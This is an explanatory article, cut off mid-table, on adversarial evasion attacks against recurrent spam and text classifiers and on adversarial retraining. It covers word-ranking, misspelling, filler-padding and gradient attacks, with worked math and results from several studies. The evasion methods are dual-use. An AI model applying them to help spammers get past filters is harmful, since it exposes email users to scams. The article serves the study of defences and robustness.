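# Adversarial robustness of recurrent spam and text classifiers, and what adversarial retraining adds

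## Spam filters, recurrent networks and adversarial retraining

A spam filter is a program that separates unwanted messages (spam) from legitimate ones (ham). Many filters learn to do this from labelled examples. Some of these use a recurrent neural network, which reads a message one word or character at a time and then outputs a probability that the message is spam. Spammers try to evade filters by misspelling words that suggest spam or by adding harmless words. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a classifier still labels messages correctly after such edits. The usual defence is adversarial retraining, which means training the classifier on attacked messages with their correct labels.

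Much of the evidence about recurrent classifiers comes from film reviews and news articles. Classifying these texts uses the same methods as filtering spam, but their writers don't make a living by evading the classifier, as spammers do.

### One message through a filter

An email filter of the kind built and attacked in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) would reduce the message "Claim the free prize!" to three tokens: claim, free, prize. Its preprocessing removes punctuation, numbers, hyperlinks and very common words such as "the", puts the remaining words in lower case and reduces them to their basic forms. A vocabulary compiled from the training messages assigns each token an integer, and padding brings every message to the same length, 350 positions in this filter. The network then replaces each integer with an embedding,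 here a vector of 50 numbers that represents the word.

Word-level models usually represent all words missing from their vocabulary with a single entry, the unknown token. In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, for instance, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) gave their film-review classifier a dictionary of 10,000 frequent words and one special keyword for everything else. A character-level model can represent ordinary misspellings because each letter is a token, but its sequences are much longer.

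The recurrent part of the network takes the embeddings in order and updates a state at each step:

h_t = tanh(w h_(t-1) + u x_t + b)

Here x_t is the embedding of token t, h_t is the state after that token, and h_0 is zero. Training sets the parameters w, u and b, and the network uses the same values at every step, so it can handle messages of any length. The function tanh maps its input to between −1 and 1. After the last token, T, an output layer converts the final state into a spam probability, p = σ(v h_T + c), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and v and c are also trained parameters.

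A toy version with single numbers in place of vectors shows the weakness. Let w = 0.5, u = 1, b = 0, v = 4 and c = −2, and let the embeddings of "claim", "free" and "prize" be 0.2, 1.0 and 0.8. The successive states are 0.20, 0.80 and 0.83, which give p = 0.79. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter blocks the message. Suppose the spammer instead types "frree", which isn't in the vocabulary, and the unknown token that replaces it has an embedding of −1. The states become 0.20, −0.72 and 0.41, p falls to 0.42, and the message gets through. The input for "prize" is the same both times, but the network combines it with a different previous state, so an edit in the middle of a message alters everything the network computes afterwards.

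Plain recurrent networks handle long messages poorly, because the error signal sent back through the steps during training tends to become extremely small or extremely large. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds a memory cell and gates that control it. Each gate is a set of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the current token and the previous state. One gate sets how much of the old cell to keep, another how much of the new token to write into it, and a third how much of the cell to pass on to the state. An LSTM can therefore retain information about an early "claim" across a long run of neutral words. A BiLSTM runs one LSTM from the first token to the last and another from the last to the first, then joins their states, so each word's representation also reflects the words after it. The filter of Hotoğlu and colleagues has a single forward LSTM layer with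 a state of 32 numbers. It correctly labelled 98.56% of unaltered test messages from the Enron corpus. That is a good score but, as the toy example suggests, it is not evidence of how well the filter handles edited messages.

### Evasion attacks

An evasion attack changes an input at test time so that a trained classifier gives the wrong label. The attacker leaves the model and its training data alone. The formal definition grew up around images, and Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, start from it. For a classifier F and an input vector x, the attacker looks for

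x' = x + δ, with ‖δ‖_p < ε and F(x') ≠ F(x).

The number ε is the attacker's budget, and the norm determines what it limits. Under the L∞ norm, ε limits how much any one coordinate can change. Under L2 it limits the Euclidean distance between the original and altered inputs, and under L0 it limits the number of coordinates that change. Papernot and colleagues write the same problem as finding the smallest δ that changes the label. A spammer only cares about changing the label from spam to ham.

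This works for images because an image already is a vector, and a slightly brighter pixel still gives an image. Text is discrete. Add 0.01 to one coordinate of the embedding of "free" and the result is, in general, the embedding of no word whatever. Gao and colleagues therefore measure the change by edit distance, the smallest number of edits that turns one text into another. Write d(x, x') for that distance and k for the number of edits allowed. The attacker then picks from the perturbation set

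S(x) = {x' : d(x, x') ≤ k}

and needs some x' in it for which F(x') ≠ F(x).

The set of strings within a given number of edits of a message grows quickly as that number rises. "Claim the free prize" has 20 characters. If the alphabet is 26 letters and a space, and the permitted edits are insertion, deletion and substitution, up to 1,107 strings are one edit away and hundreds of thousands are two edits away. The set also has no gradient to follow, so a search has to try individual strings.

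Edit distance is also a rough proxy for a spammer's goals. It ignores meaning, so "free" and "fee" are only one deletion apart. It also counts a paragraph of harmless text added to the end of a message as hundreds of edits, although the sales pitch is unchanged. Spam studies therefore tend to set their own rules for which edits are allowed, and their robustness figures are comparable only if those perturbation sets are comparable. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) allows visible edits only to words on a list of 500 frequent spam keywords, with at most one character changed per keyword and no changes inside a web address, email address or phone number. The last rule seems the most realistic of the three, since a scam with a broken link makes no money.

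Attacks also differ in how much the attacker can see. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Some filters return a spam score, which shows whether an edit helped even slightly, and others return only "spam" or "not spam". Gradient attacks on recurrent networks need white-box access, but misspelling attacks like those Gao and colleagues devised need only queries.

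### Adversarial retraining

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small on the training messages. The loss L for a spam message is −log p, so it is near zero when the filter gives a high spam probability and large when it gives a low one. In the toy example the extra "r" raised the loss from 0.23 to 0.88. Adversarial retraining, in its strict form, minimises the loss on the worst edit the attacker could have made:

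min over θ of Σ_(x,y) [ max over x' in S(x) of L(f_θ(x'), y) ]

Here f_θ is the network with parameters θ, y is the correct label, and the sum runs over the training set. The inner maximum is an attack, and the outer minimum is training. When only spammers edit their messages, S(x) for a ham message contains just the message itself, so the formula leaves ham unchanged.

The awkward part is that the worst edit depends on θ. Each time training changes the network, the most damaging misspelling may change as well, and somebody has to search for it again among all those strings. Many spam studies do something much simpler. They attack a trained filter, add the successful messages to the training data with the label "spam", and train again, once. Salman and colleagues describe this as the typical approach in work on SMS filters, and the retraining step in their own study has the same form: they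 attacked a 10% sample of spam messages, added the results to the training set and retrained. (They drew the sample from their test set, so a retrained model may meet close relatives of its training messages when its turn comes to be tested.)

Training once on attacked copies lowers the loss on the particular edits that fooled an earlier model. It does not necessarily lower the maximum in the formula, and the measured result depends on how the test is run. A stored attack reuses the examples made against the earlier model, while a fresh attack runs the search again on the retrained model. The fresh attack is the harder test because it can find weaknesses that retraining left or created.

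### Metrics and corpora

Suppose a test set holds 400 spam and 600 ham messages, and the attacker edits only the spam.

| Messages | Labelled spam | Labelled ham | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, unaltered | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| Spam, after the attack | 190 | 210 | 400 |
| Ham | 6 | 594 | 600 |

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered messages that the filter labels correctly, (380 + 594)/1,000, or 97.4%. Accuracy under attack is the same share after the attacked spam replaces the original, (190 + 594)/1,000, or 78.4%. Spam recall, the share of spam that the filter catches, drops from 95% to 47.5%. The attack success rate counts only messages that the filter labeled correctly before the attack. If the 20 spam messages it missed then still get through, the attack has gotten 190 of the other 380 past the filter, a success rate of 50%. The false positive rate is the share of ham that the filter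 blocks, 6 out of 600, or 1%.

The same attack can thus appear as a loss of 19 points or nearly 48, depending on whether the study counts the unaltered ham. The false positive rate also matters, because a filter that blocks every message has perfect spam recall under any attack, and retraining on increasingly strange spam can push a filter somewhat toward blocking everything.

Four datasets recur in this literature, three of email and one of text messages. Hotoğlu and colleagues report the counts given here for the email datasets. Enron Spam combines 16,545 ham messages from Enron employees' mailboxes with 17,171 spam messages from four other sources. TREC 2007, from the filtering tasks of the Text Retrieval Conference, has 25,220 ham and 50,199 spam messages. SpamAssassin, an archive kept by the open-source filter project of the same name, has 6,954 ham and 2,400 spam messages. The UCI SMS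 Spam collection is the usual starting point for work on text messages. Salman and colleagues include it in a larger set of about 67,000 messages from 2012 to 2024, about 39% of them spam.

The ratio of ham to spam in a dataset affects the scores. A filter that lets everything through would reach 74% accuracy on SpamAssassin and 33% on TREC 2007. Enron's ham comes from one company and its spam from elsewhere, so a classifier can probably do well there partly by learning energy-trading vocabulary.

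### Earlier attacks on word-counting filters

Attacks on spam filters are older than attacks on recurrent networks. The early targets were filters such as naive Bayes, which gives each word a weight according to how much more often it occurs in spam than in ham, adds up the weights and compares the total with a threshold. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats the contest as a game between a classifier and an adversary, each with its own gains and losses. In the paper's simplest scenario, the adversary gains 20 units for every spam message that passes and loses one unit per added word, so it is worth adding up to 20 words. The classifier loses 1 unit for a missed spam message and 10, 100 or 1,000 for a blocked ham message. Dalvi and colleagues worked out which changes bring a message below the threshold at the smallest loss to the adversary. They then built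 a filter that allows for these changes by adding up the probabilities of all the spam messages that an optimal adversary would have turned into the message being judged.

They tested this on Ling-Spam, a corpus from a linguistics mailing list with 481 spam messages. At the lowest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, plain naive Bayes missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages and all 481 after the adversary added words. The adversary-aware filter missed 93 of the attacked messages and blocked no legitimate mail. It did less well when the adversary replaced words with synonyms, missing 164 messages where the plain filter missed 408. These very large gains rest on the generous assumptions that each side knows the other's costs and that the adversary plans as if the filter were unaware of it.

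When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for several rounds, relearning the word weights each time, the filter's average score swung between two values. Words that the adversary used heavily in one round stopped counting as signs of legitimate mail in the next. The adversary then dropped them, and they became signs of legitimate mail again.

*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter. Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. One was naive Bayes and the other was maximum entropy, which also sums word weights but chooses them to separate the classes directly. Their passive attacker sends no queries and guesses at "good words", which are common in ordinary English and rare in spam. The active attacker finds a message that the filter only just blocks, then adds one dictionary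 word at a time and notes which additions get it through. A version of this search that takes more queries also ranks the words by strength. They measured each attack by the number of added words needed to get half of the blocked spam past the filter.

| Attack | Naive Bayes: words (queries) | Maximum entropy: words (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, best word list | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Active, first good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
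| Active, strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum-entropy filter did better on unaltered mail, missing 31% fewer spam messages at the same false positive rate of 10%. But it was far easier to beat for an attacker who could send queries, because it put large weights on individual words.

Lowd and Meek also retrained their filters. They added good words to the spam in a set of 5,000 messages, gave those messages extra weight in training, and tested on another 5,000. Before retraining, the strongest word lists had cut the amount of spam blocked by 87% for naive Bayes and by 99.9% for maximum entropy. After retraining, no attack cut it by more than 0.15% for either filter. The test used stored attacks, with word lists found by searching against the original filters, and Lowd and Meek report no new search against the retrained ones. They write that they "assume (and hope!)"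 that retraining can outpace the spammers' search for new words. The swings that Dalvi and colleagues saw are a reason to doubt that one round of retraining would be enough.

In a filter that adds up word weights, a good word has the same effect in every message, so attackers can use one list for millions of emails. In a recurrent network, a word's effect depends on the network's state at that point in the message, so attackers have to find out which words matter in each message. Papernot and colleagues did this with gradients in 2016, and Gao and colleagues did it with queries in 2018.

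## White-box experiments: attacks that use the network's gradients

A white-box attacker can calculate gradients, which measure how the spam score would respond to a small change in any part of a message. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights to adjust them and lower the loss. The attacker computes gradients with respect to the input and edits the message instead of the weights, in order to raise the loss.

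Hotoğlu and colleagues review gradient attacks on spam filters that use support vector machines, decision trees, logistic regression and other non-recurrent models. Their own attacks on an LSTM filter were black-box.

### Gradients through a loop

The chain rule gives the derivative of a calculation made of successive steps. A recurrent network feeds its state back into itself, and the chain rule can't be applied directly to this loop. Unfolding the loop solves this by writing out a separate copy of the cell for each token. A message of 350 tokens then becomes an ordinary network of 350 layers that share the same weights.

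Take the toy filter from earlier, with w = 0.5, u = 1 and b = 0, and give it the two-word message "free claim". The inputs are 1.0 and 0.2, so the states are

h_1 = tanh(1.0) = 0.76

h_2 = tanh(0.5 × 0.76 + 0.2) = 0.52

The derivative of tanh(z) is 1 − tanh²(z). "Claim" acts on the final state directly, but the influence of "free" also has to pass through the recurrent weight and a further tanh:

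∂h_2/∂x_2 = u(1 − h_2²) = 0.73

∂h_2/∂x_1 = u(1 − h_1²) × w(1 − h_2²) = 0.42 × 0.36 = 0.15

The final state therefore changes by about 0.73 per unit of change in the input for "claim", and by only 0.15 per unit for "free". Each further word would multiply both effects by another factor of w(1 − h²), which can't exceed 0.5 in this network. After ten more words, less than a thousandth of an edit's effect would remain, so a spammer would influence this filter most by editing the end of the message.

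Gradients are reliable only for small changes, though, and word swaps are rarely small. In the earlier message "claim free prize", misspelling "free" moved its embedding from 1 to −1. Based on the gradient at the original message, the final state should fall by 0.11. It fell by 0.42, because tanh is fairly flat at the starting point and much steeper further along. This may be partly why gradients ranked words worse than queries did when Gao and colleagues attacked a filter trained on Enron mail.

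### Gates, pooling and a second direction

Recurrent classifiers in actual use have features that change where edits count. An LSTM updates its memory cell by

c_t = f_t c_(t−1) + i_t g_t

where f_t is the forget gate (the share of the old cell to keep), i_t is the input gate and g_t is the new content. Apart from indirect effects through the gates, the influence of an early word shrinks by the factor f_t at each step. If the forget gate stays at 0.99, 37% of that influence survives 100 steps. If it stays at 0.9, about 0.003% survives. So an LSTM can remain sensitive to the first line of an email, but only if training has taught it to keep the gate almost fully open.

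Pooling gives the output layer a summary of all the states, such as their average or maximum, instead of only the final state. For the toy message, with the same weights throughout, pooling and a right-to-left pass alter the effects per unit of change as follows.

| What the output layer receives | Effect of "free" | Effect of "claim" |
|---|---|---|
| Final state, left to right | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Average of both states | 0.29 | 0.36 |
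| Final state, right to left | 0.36 | 0.17 |

A BiLSTM without pooling joins the final states of the two passes, so it should respond most to words at either end of a text and least to those in the middle. Maini, Kolluru and colleagues (2020), in *Why and when should you pool?*, found this in BiLSTMs trained on reviews and on answers to questions. After the network without pooling had trained on 500 film reviews, its gradient in the middle of a review had shrunk to the order of 10⁻⁶. It recovered slowly with more training, while the pooled networks had nearly level gradients from the start. They also replaced short runs of words with the unknown token, as a misspelling attack would, and measured the change in the classifier's confidence. Replacing words near the ends had the most effect on the network without pooling, while position made little difference to the pooled networks.

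Spammers could exploit this bias. Maini and colleagues surrounded each film review with random Wikipedia sentences, so that two-thirds of the text was filler, and trained on 10,000 such examples. The BiLSTM without pooling scored 50.3%, no better than guessing, whereas mean pooling reached 84.1% and max pooling 86.0%. With the filler at one end only, the BiLSTM scored 85.9%. Maini and colleagues remark that adversaries could easily attack the middle of a text. Single-word edits there would probably have little effect, since the network hardly responds to the middle, but a sales pitch placed between two blocks of harmless text might well get through. Mean pooling, which averages the states, also lost a lot of accuracy when the filler appeared only at test time, as it would in a new spam campaign. Max pooling and attention, which computes a weighted average of the states, lost less.

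### Replacing words until the label flips

Papernot and colleagues attacked an LSTM that averaged its states, so a word anywhere in a review had a short path to the output. The network represented each word as an embedding of 128 numbers. The attack had four steps.

1. Compute the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input number. The classifier has only two classes, positive and negative, so lowering the score of the current class is enough, and the attacker needs only that part of the table.
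2. Choose a word in the review. The algorithm doesn't specify which.
3. Search the 10,000-word dictionary for the replacement that best fits the signs of the derivatives.
4. Make the swap and run the classifier again. If the label is unchanged, go back to step 2.

The third step is how the method copes with discrete text. Write x_i for the embedding of the chosen word, J_i for the derivatives of the current class's score with respect to it, and z for the embedding of a candidate. The algorithm picks the z that minimises

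‖sgn(x_i − z) − sgn(J_i)‖

The ideal replacement has a lower number than the old word wherever raising that number in the embedding would raise the score of the current class, and a higher number wherever raising it would lower the score. Suppose an embedding had three numbers, the old word were (0.2, 0.5, −0.1) and the derivatives had the signs (+, −, +). A candidate at (−0.3, 0.9, −0.4) differs from the old word in the right direction on all three numbers, while one at (0.1, 0.4, 0.3) does so only on the first. The algorithm would choose the first candidate, although the second is closer to the old word. Because the algorithm ignores distance, nothing keeps the new word similar in meaning to the old one, or near enough for the gradient to be a good guide. As printed, the algorithm also keeps using the Jacobian of the original review after each swap.

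The attack made the network misclassify the 2,000 reviews it had been trained on, all of which it had labelled correctly before. It changed an average of 9.18 words in reviews averaging 71.06 words, about 13% of the text. The network's accuracy on some 500 test reviews was only 78.21%, so it had overfitted badly, and Papernot and colleagues give no attack results for reviews it hadn't seen. The attack keeps changing words until the label flips, with no limit on edits, so the number of words changed is more informative than the 100% error rate. Even that number is a weak guide to how a spam filter would fare, since the network classified sentiment.

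### Whether the edited reviews kept their meaning

In one published example, the attack replaced "I" with "Excellent" in the sentence "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night," and the classifier changed its answer. A reader would still take the sentence as negative, but would notice that something was wrong with it. Papernot and colleagues report no test with human readers and leave grammar and meaning to future work. With nine such swaps in a 71-word review, some edited reviews may have become mixed or unintelligible, which would make their original labels doubtful.

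Later attacks tried to preserve a text's meaning by allowing only synonyms, with limited success. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate from 1 to 5 whether the edits made by two such attacks preserved meaning, with 4, "agree", as the pass mark. One attack, on an LSTM trained on film reviews, averaged 2.70. The other, on BERT, a transformer model, averaged 3.28, and its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20% when Morris and colleagues tightened its constraints to match human judgement. Both attacks already limited how far a replacement could be from the original word. Papernot and colleagues had no such limit, so their edits would probably have preserved meaning no better.

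In one respect, an attacker can alter spam more freely than a film review. Adding "excellent" to a negative review adds evidence for the opposite label, but an advert for fake watches is still just as much spam with the word added. The spammer does have to preserve the offer and the link, and a rule that swaps any word for any other could destroy both.

### Swapping single characters

Misspellings preserve meaning better, because readers correct them easily. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018) used gradients to find the most damaging ones. Their target was a CharCNN-LSTM, which builds a representation of each word from its characters and then processes the words in order. It had 25-dimensional character embeddings, 1,000 convolution filters each spanning six characters, and two stacked LSTM layers with 500 units each. A single dense layer after the last recurrent state classified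 each article into one of four news topics (world, sports, business, and science and technology). The data was AG's News, with 120,000 training and 7,600 test articles.

HotFlip represents each character as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in the place of that character and 0 everywhere else. Swapping character a for character b subtracts 1 in one place and adds 1 in another. The first-order estimate of the change in the loss L is therefore

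ΔL ≈ ∂L/∂x^(b) − ∂L/∂x^(a)

where both derivatives are taken at the position of the swap. If the derivative is 0.9 for "3" and 0.1 for "e", replacing "e" with "3" should raise the loss by about 0.8. One forward pass and one backward pass supply the derivatives for every character at every position, so they rank all possible swaps at once. In "Claim the free prize", with an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, there are 520 of them. An attacker without gradients would have to run all 520 edited messages through the filter to compare them. HotFlip treats an insertion or deletion as a series of swaps, since the remaining characters of the word all shift by one place.

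One swap is often not enough, and the best pair of swaps may not include the best single swap. HotFlip therefore uses a beam search, which keeps several partly edited texts at each step. It computes new gradients for each text, extends each with promising swaps, and keeps the results with the highest total estimated increase in loss. A search that keeps b texts and makes up to r edits takes on the order of b × r forward and backward passes. Trying every swap at each step would multiply the number of passes by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet.

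The attack kept ten candidate texts at a time and could change up to 10% of the characters. It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the articles tried, even when success required the classifier to give the wrong topic at least 90% confidence. When 50% confidence in a wrong topic was enough, the attack changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. Sometimes it needed to change only one character, as when replacing "mood" with "mooP" moved an article about Soweto from world news, at 57% confidence, to science and technology, at 95%. The attack could only create words outside the vocabulary, so it could not turn one real word into another. Crowd workers could still sort the attacked articles by topic, with a median accuracy of 85.71%, compared with 87.49% on clean text.

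A character-level model doesn't need an unknown token, but it can represent a misspelling as something close to the wrong word. In the CharCNN-LSTM, changing one letter of "local" produced "loral", whose nearest neighbour was "moral". An attacker can use gradients to find such misspellings.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried word swaps on a convolutional sentiment classifier with no recurrent layer. They required the old and new words to have similar embeddings and the same part of speech, among other rules. With one or two swaps, they could fool the classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. Papernot and colleagues used a different network and different texts, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the rules about meaning probably explain much of the gap between 2% and 100%.

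HotFlip also has practical limits for a spammer. It needs the filter's parameters, and, as *White-to-Black* (2019) points out, it has to start a new search for every message because it reuses nothing from earlier ones.

### Retraining on character swaps

Because finding the swaps takes little computation, Ebrahimi and colleagues could generate new ones against the current network throughout training. They compared this method with ordinary training and two other kinds of adversarial retraining, then ran the beam-search attack on each network, using the full test set and no minimum confidence.

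| Training method | Error on clean text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Character changes found by random queries | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Noise added to character embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip swaps | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Retraining on HotFlip swaps gave the largest gain and also slightly improved accuracy on clean text. If the attack success rate counts only articles the network classified correctly before the attack, accuracy under attack rose from about 2% to about 28%. Ebrahimi and colleagues still call the remaining error unacceptable.

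They attribute this to the difference between the attacks used in training and testing. To save time in training, they computed the gradient once and applied all the top-ranked swaps together, changing 20% of the characters. The test attack used beam search, which recalculates the gradient after each swap and so finds combinations that didn't appear in training. Training with noise added to the embeddings helped less than training with real swaps, perhaps because most noisy embeddings don't correspond to any character an attacker could type.

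Ebrahimi and colleagues retrained and tested the network only on character swaps, because insertions and deletions took too long to generate. The result therefore doesn't show whether a network retrained on swaps such as "pr1ze" would correctly classify text with insertions such as "prizze", the sort of change a spammer would try next.

### When a damaging perturbation must exist

These attacks find perturbations by searching for them. Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020), in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, looked for conditions under which one is guaranteed to exist. They treat the network's state as a point moving through space and compare its path under the original input with its path under a perturbed input. The gap e between the two paths changes according to

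de/dt = A e + B δ

where δ is the perturbation, A describes how the existing gap carries over through the recurrent weights, and B describes how the perturbation enters the state. The main theorem says that some perturbation will make the gap grow steadily if μ(−A) < 0. Here μ is the matrix measure, which bounds how fast a system can grow or shrink. The condition means that a gap, once opened, keeps widening with no further push. A second theorem covers a perturbation that the attacker computes step by step as the input arrives. It adds the mild requirement that the input can always act on the gap, or formally that Bᵀe, with B evaluated at zero perturbation, is zero only when e is.

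For the toy filter, the condition is w(1 − h²) > 1, which contains the same factor as the unfolded gradient. It fails for w = 0.5, where gaps always shrink. For w = 1.5, it holds as long as the states stay between about −0.58 and 0.58. No weight can make it hold for all states, because tanh keeps both paths between −1 and 1, so the gap between them can't grow forever. Yet the paper's own example for tanh networks requires the inequality to hold for every state in that range. For a single-number state, this would require cosh²(w) < w, which is impossible because cosh²(w) is at least 1 + w². The guarantee therefore seems useful only for stretches of a sequence in which the states stay away from −1 and 1.

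The theorems show that the states move apart when the condition holds, but the label flips only if the perturbed state crosses the decision boundary, and Deka and colleagues note that this needs a stronger condition. A network that fails the theorems' condition can also be vulnerable. The toy filter fails it, with w = 0.5, and "frree" still got past the filter.

The theorems also don't apply to discrete text, because their proofs let δ take any real values, as it can with sensor readings or pixels. When a recurrent network processed handwritten digits row by row, changes of up to 0.1 per pixel cut its accuracy from 96% to 30%. Word embeddings form a finite set, and an embedding perturbed as in the theorem will usually fall between them. For an LSTM trained on film reviews, Deka and colleagues therefore had to use a heuristic like that of Papernot and colleagues. They used the language model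 GPT-2 and a part-of-speech tagger to generate 20 plausible replacements for each word, then chose the nearest one that lay in roughly the direction of the computed perturbation.

They illustrate this attack with two sample reviews, and the edits distort the meaning of both. In the negative review, the attack changed "really bad" to "really fantastic", though the edited text still ended by calling the film garbage. In the positive review, it introduced "extremely flawed" and "terrible moments", so the classifier's switch to "negative" was arguably reasonable given the new text.

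## Black-box experiments: attacks that only query the filter

Few spammers see a filter's parameters, but anyone can open an email account, send messages to it and check which ones reach the inbox. Black-box attacks use queries like these. Most published attacks also need the filter's spam score, which the inbox doesn't show.

### How DeepWordBug ranks words

DeepWordBug, the attack that Gao and colleagues devised, ranks the words of a message by importance and then misspells the ones at the top. To rank them, it compares the filter's scores for slightly different versions of the text. Let F be the score for the correct class, which for a spam message is the spam probability, and let x_1, …, x_n be the tokens. The paper defines four measures of the importance of token x_i:

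- **Replace-one score:** F(x_1, …, x_i, …, x_n) − F(x_1, …, x'_i, …, x_n), where x'_i is the unknown token. This is the drop in the score when the filter can't recognise the word.
- **Temporal head score:** F(x_1, …, x_i) − F(x_1, …, x_(i−1)). This is the change when the filter, reading from the start, takes in one more word.
- **Temporal tail score:** F(x_i, …, x_n) − F(x_(i+1), …, x_n). This does the same for the end of the message, with and without the word.
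- **Combined score:** the head score plus λ times the tail score, where the attacker chooses λ.

For "claim free prize", the toy filter from earlier gives the following scores, if the unknown token again has an embedding of −1.

| Word | Replace-one | Temporal head | Temporal tail | Combined (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claim | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| free | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
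| prize | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

Misspelling "prize" would lower the spam probability from 0.79 to 0.02, while misspelling "free" would lower it only to 0.42. "Prize" is therefore the better target, and the replace-one and temporal tail scores both rank it first. The temporal head score ranks it last, because the filter already rates "claim free" as spam and another suspicious word adds little to the probability. This error partly carries over to the combined score, which ranks "free" first.

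Ranking the words takes few queries. For a 190-word message, the replace-one score needs 191, one for the original and one for each word. A recurrent network can produce all the head scores in a single pass, but only if the attacker can read its output after every word. An attacker who can only submit whole messages has to send each opening stretch separately. After ranking the words, DeepWordBug sends no more queries. It edits them in ranked order until it has used up its edit budget, without checking whether the label has already flipped.

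### Turning a word into the unknown token

DeepWordBug misspells a word by swapping two neighbouring letters, or by substituting, deleting or inserting one. Against a word-level filter, the aim is only to produce a string outside the vocabulary. There are about 8 billion possible seven-letter strings and, as Gao and colleagues point out, a vocabulary often has no more than 50,000 words, so a random edit to a long word rarely produces another real word. The type of edit therefore made little difference in their tests, except that a swap counts as two edits and so reaches the edit limit sooner. Results were also similar for vocabularies of 5,000 to 20,000 words.

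Readers can see these misspellings, unlike invisible characters or homoglyphs. But Gao and colleagues cite psychological research in which people read text with jumbled letters only about 11% more slowly.

### Results on Enron mail

Gao and colleagues mainly attacked a BiLSTM with a state of 100 numbers in each direction. They also attacked a character-level convolutional network (CNN), which has no recurrent layer and detects patterns in short runs of characters. They allowed 30 letter substitutions per message. Enron messages averaged 190 words, so the attack misspelled about 16% of the words in an average message. Half the messages had 150 words or fewer, and the attack misspelled at least a fifth of the words in these.

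| How the attack chose what to edit | BiLSTM accuracy | Character CNN accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.4% | 95.6% |
| At random | 67.8% | 85.5% |
| Largest gradient (white-box) | 76.7% | 69.0% |
| Replace-one score | 39.1% | 76.4% |
| Temporal head score | 56.3% | 85.1% |
| Temporal tail score | 25.8% | 78.7% |
| Combined score | 48.1% | 75.4% |

When the attack used the temporal tail score, the BiLSTM misclassified about three in four messages, much worse than guessing. With the combined score, 90% of the messages that fooled the network were misclassified with a confidence above 0.9, so a rule that sets aside uncertain messages would catch few of them.

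Against the BiLSTM, choosing words by gradient worked less well than choosing them at random. Gao and colleagues conclude that the gradient is a poor measure of a word's importance, which fits the earlier toy example. But the conclusion doesn't hold for the character CNN, where ranking by gradient did more damage than ranking by any of the four query-based scores.

Misspelling words at random reduced the BiLSTM's accuracy on Enron by 29.7% of its original value, compared with 0.6% to 10.5% on the study's other seven datasets, which cover news, reviews and similar texts. The Enron filter seems to react to unknown words themselves, regardless of which words they replace.

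Later papers sometimes quote different figures. For example, Hotoğlu and colleagues report that DeepWordBug cut accuracy on Enron from 99% to 40%, which doesn't match the current version of the DeepWordBug paper.

Apart from retraining, Gao and colleagues tried one defence, an automatic spelling corrector placed in front of an LSTM that sorted news articles into four topics. When the attack substituted one letter per word, the corrector raised accuracy from 12% to 75%. When the attack deleted two letters per word, the corrector raised accuracy from 14% to only 34%, where random guessing would achieve 25%. Correction therefore helps against the mildest misspellings, but an attacker can get around it by making slightly larger changes to each word.

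### Attacks that carry over to other filters

A spammer who can't query the real filter might train a substitute, attack that, and hope that the same messages fool both. Gao and colleagues tested this with four recurrent classifiers: an LSTM and a BiLSTM that started from random embeddings, and another of each that started from GloVe, a published set of word vectors. Texts that DeepWordBug had edited to fool one classifier cut the accuracy of the others from around 90% to between 20% and 50%. These texts were probably news articles, because the recurrent filters scored above 96% on Enron, well above the 90% starting accuracy here.

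Misspellings probably carry over so well because every word-level classifier turns them into the unknown token. The effect of synonyms depends more on what a particular network has learned. In *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems*, Kuleshov, Thakoor and colleagues (2018) replaced words in restaurant and shop reviews with synonyms until an LSTM misclassified most of the reviews. A word-level CNN still classified 64% of the edited reviews correctly and a character-level CNN 83%, compared with about 95% on unaltered reviews. A spammer's substitute filter would therefore be most useful if it tokenized text the same way as the real one.

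### One word list against six filters

Hotoğlu and colleagues ran a wider range of attacks in 2025, on six kinds of filter and three corpora (SpamAssassin, Enron and TREC 2007). Besides their LSTM, they trained an LSTM with attention, a CNN, a plain feed-forward network and a transformer. The sixth filter used DistilBERT, a compact transformer already trained on a large body of general text. They edited characters, words and sentences, and tested the filters on whole emails written by a language model.

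They added a new way to rank words, the spam weight:

SW(x_i) = F(x_i)

A word's spam weight is the spam probability that an LSTM gives to a message consisting of that word alone. In the toy filter, "claim" gets 0.23, "free" 0.74 and "prize" 0.66. The attacker needs one query per vocabulary word and can then reuse the list for every message, much as Lowd and Meek's attacker reused a list of good words. Computing the spam weights took less than a minute, while computing replace-one scores took hours. In spam messages the attack changed words with high weights, and in ham messages it changed words with low weights.

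The table gives accuracy on Enron when the attack used spam weights to select 3% of the words in the corpus. The insertion attack made each selected word 30% longer by adding random letters.

| Filter | No attack | Unknown token | Inserted characters | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.56% | 55.38% | 64.43% | 96.34% |
| LSTM with attention | 99.08% | 76.32% | 79.88% | 97.42% |
| CNN | 98.90% | 88.82% | 77.11% | 97.14% |
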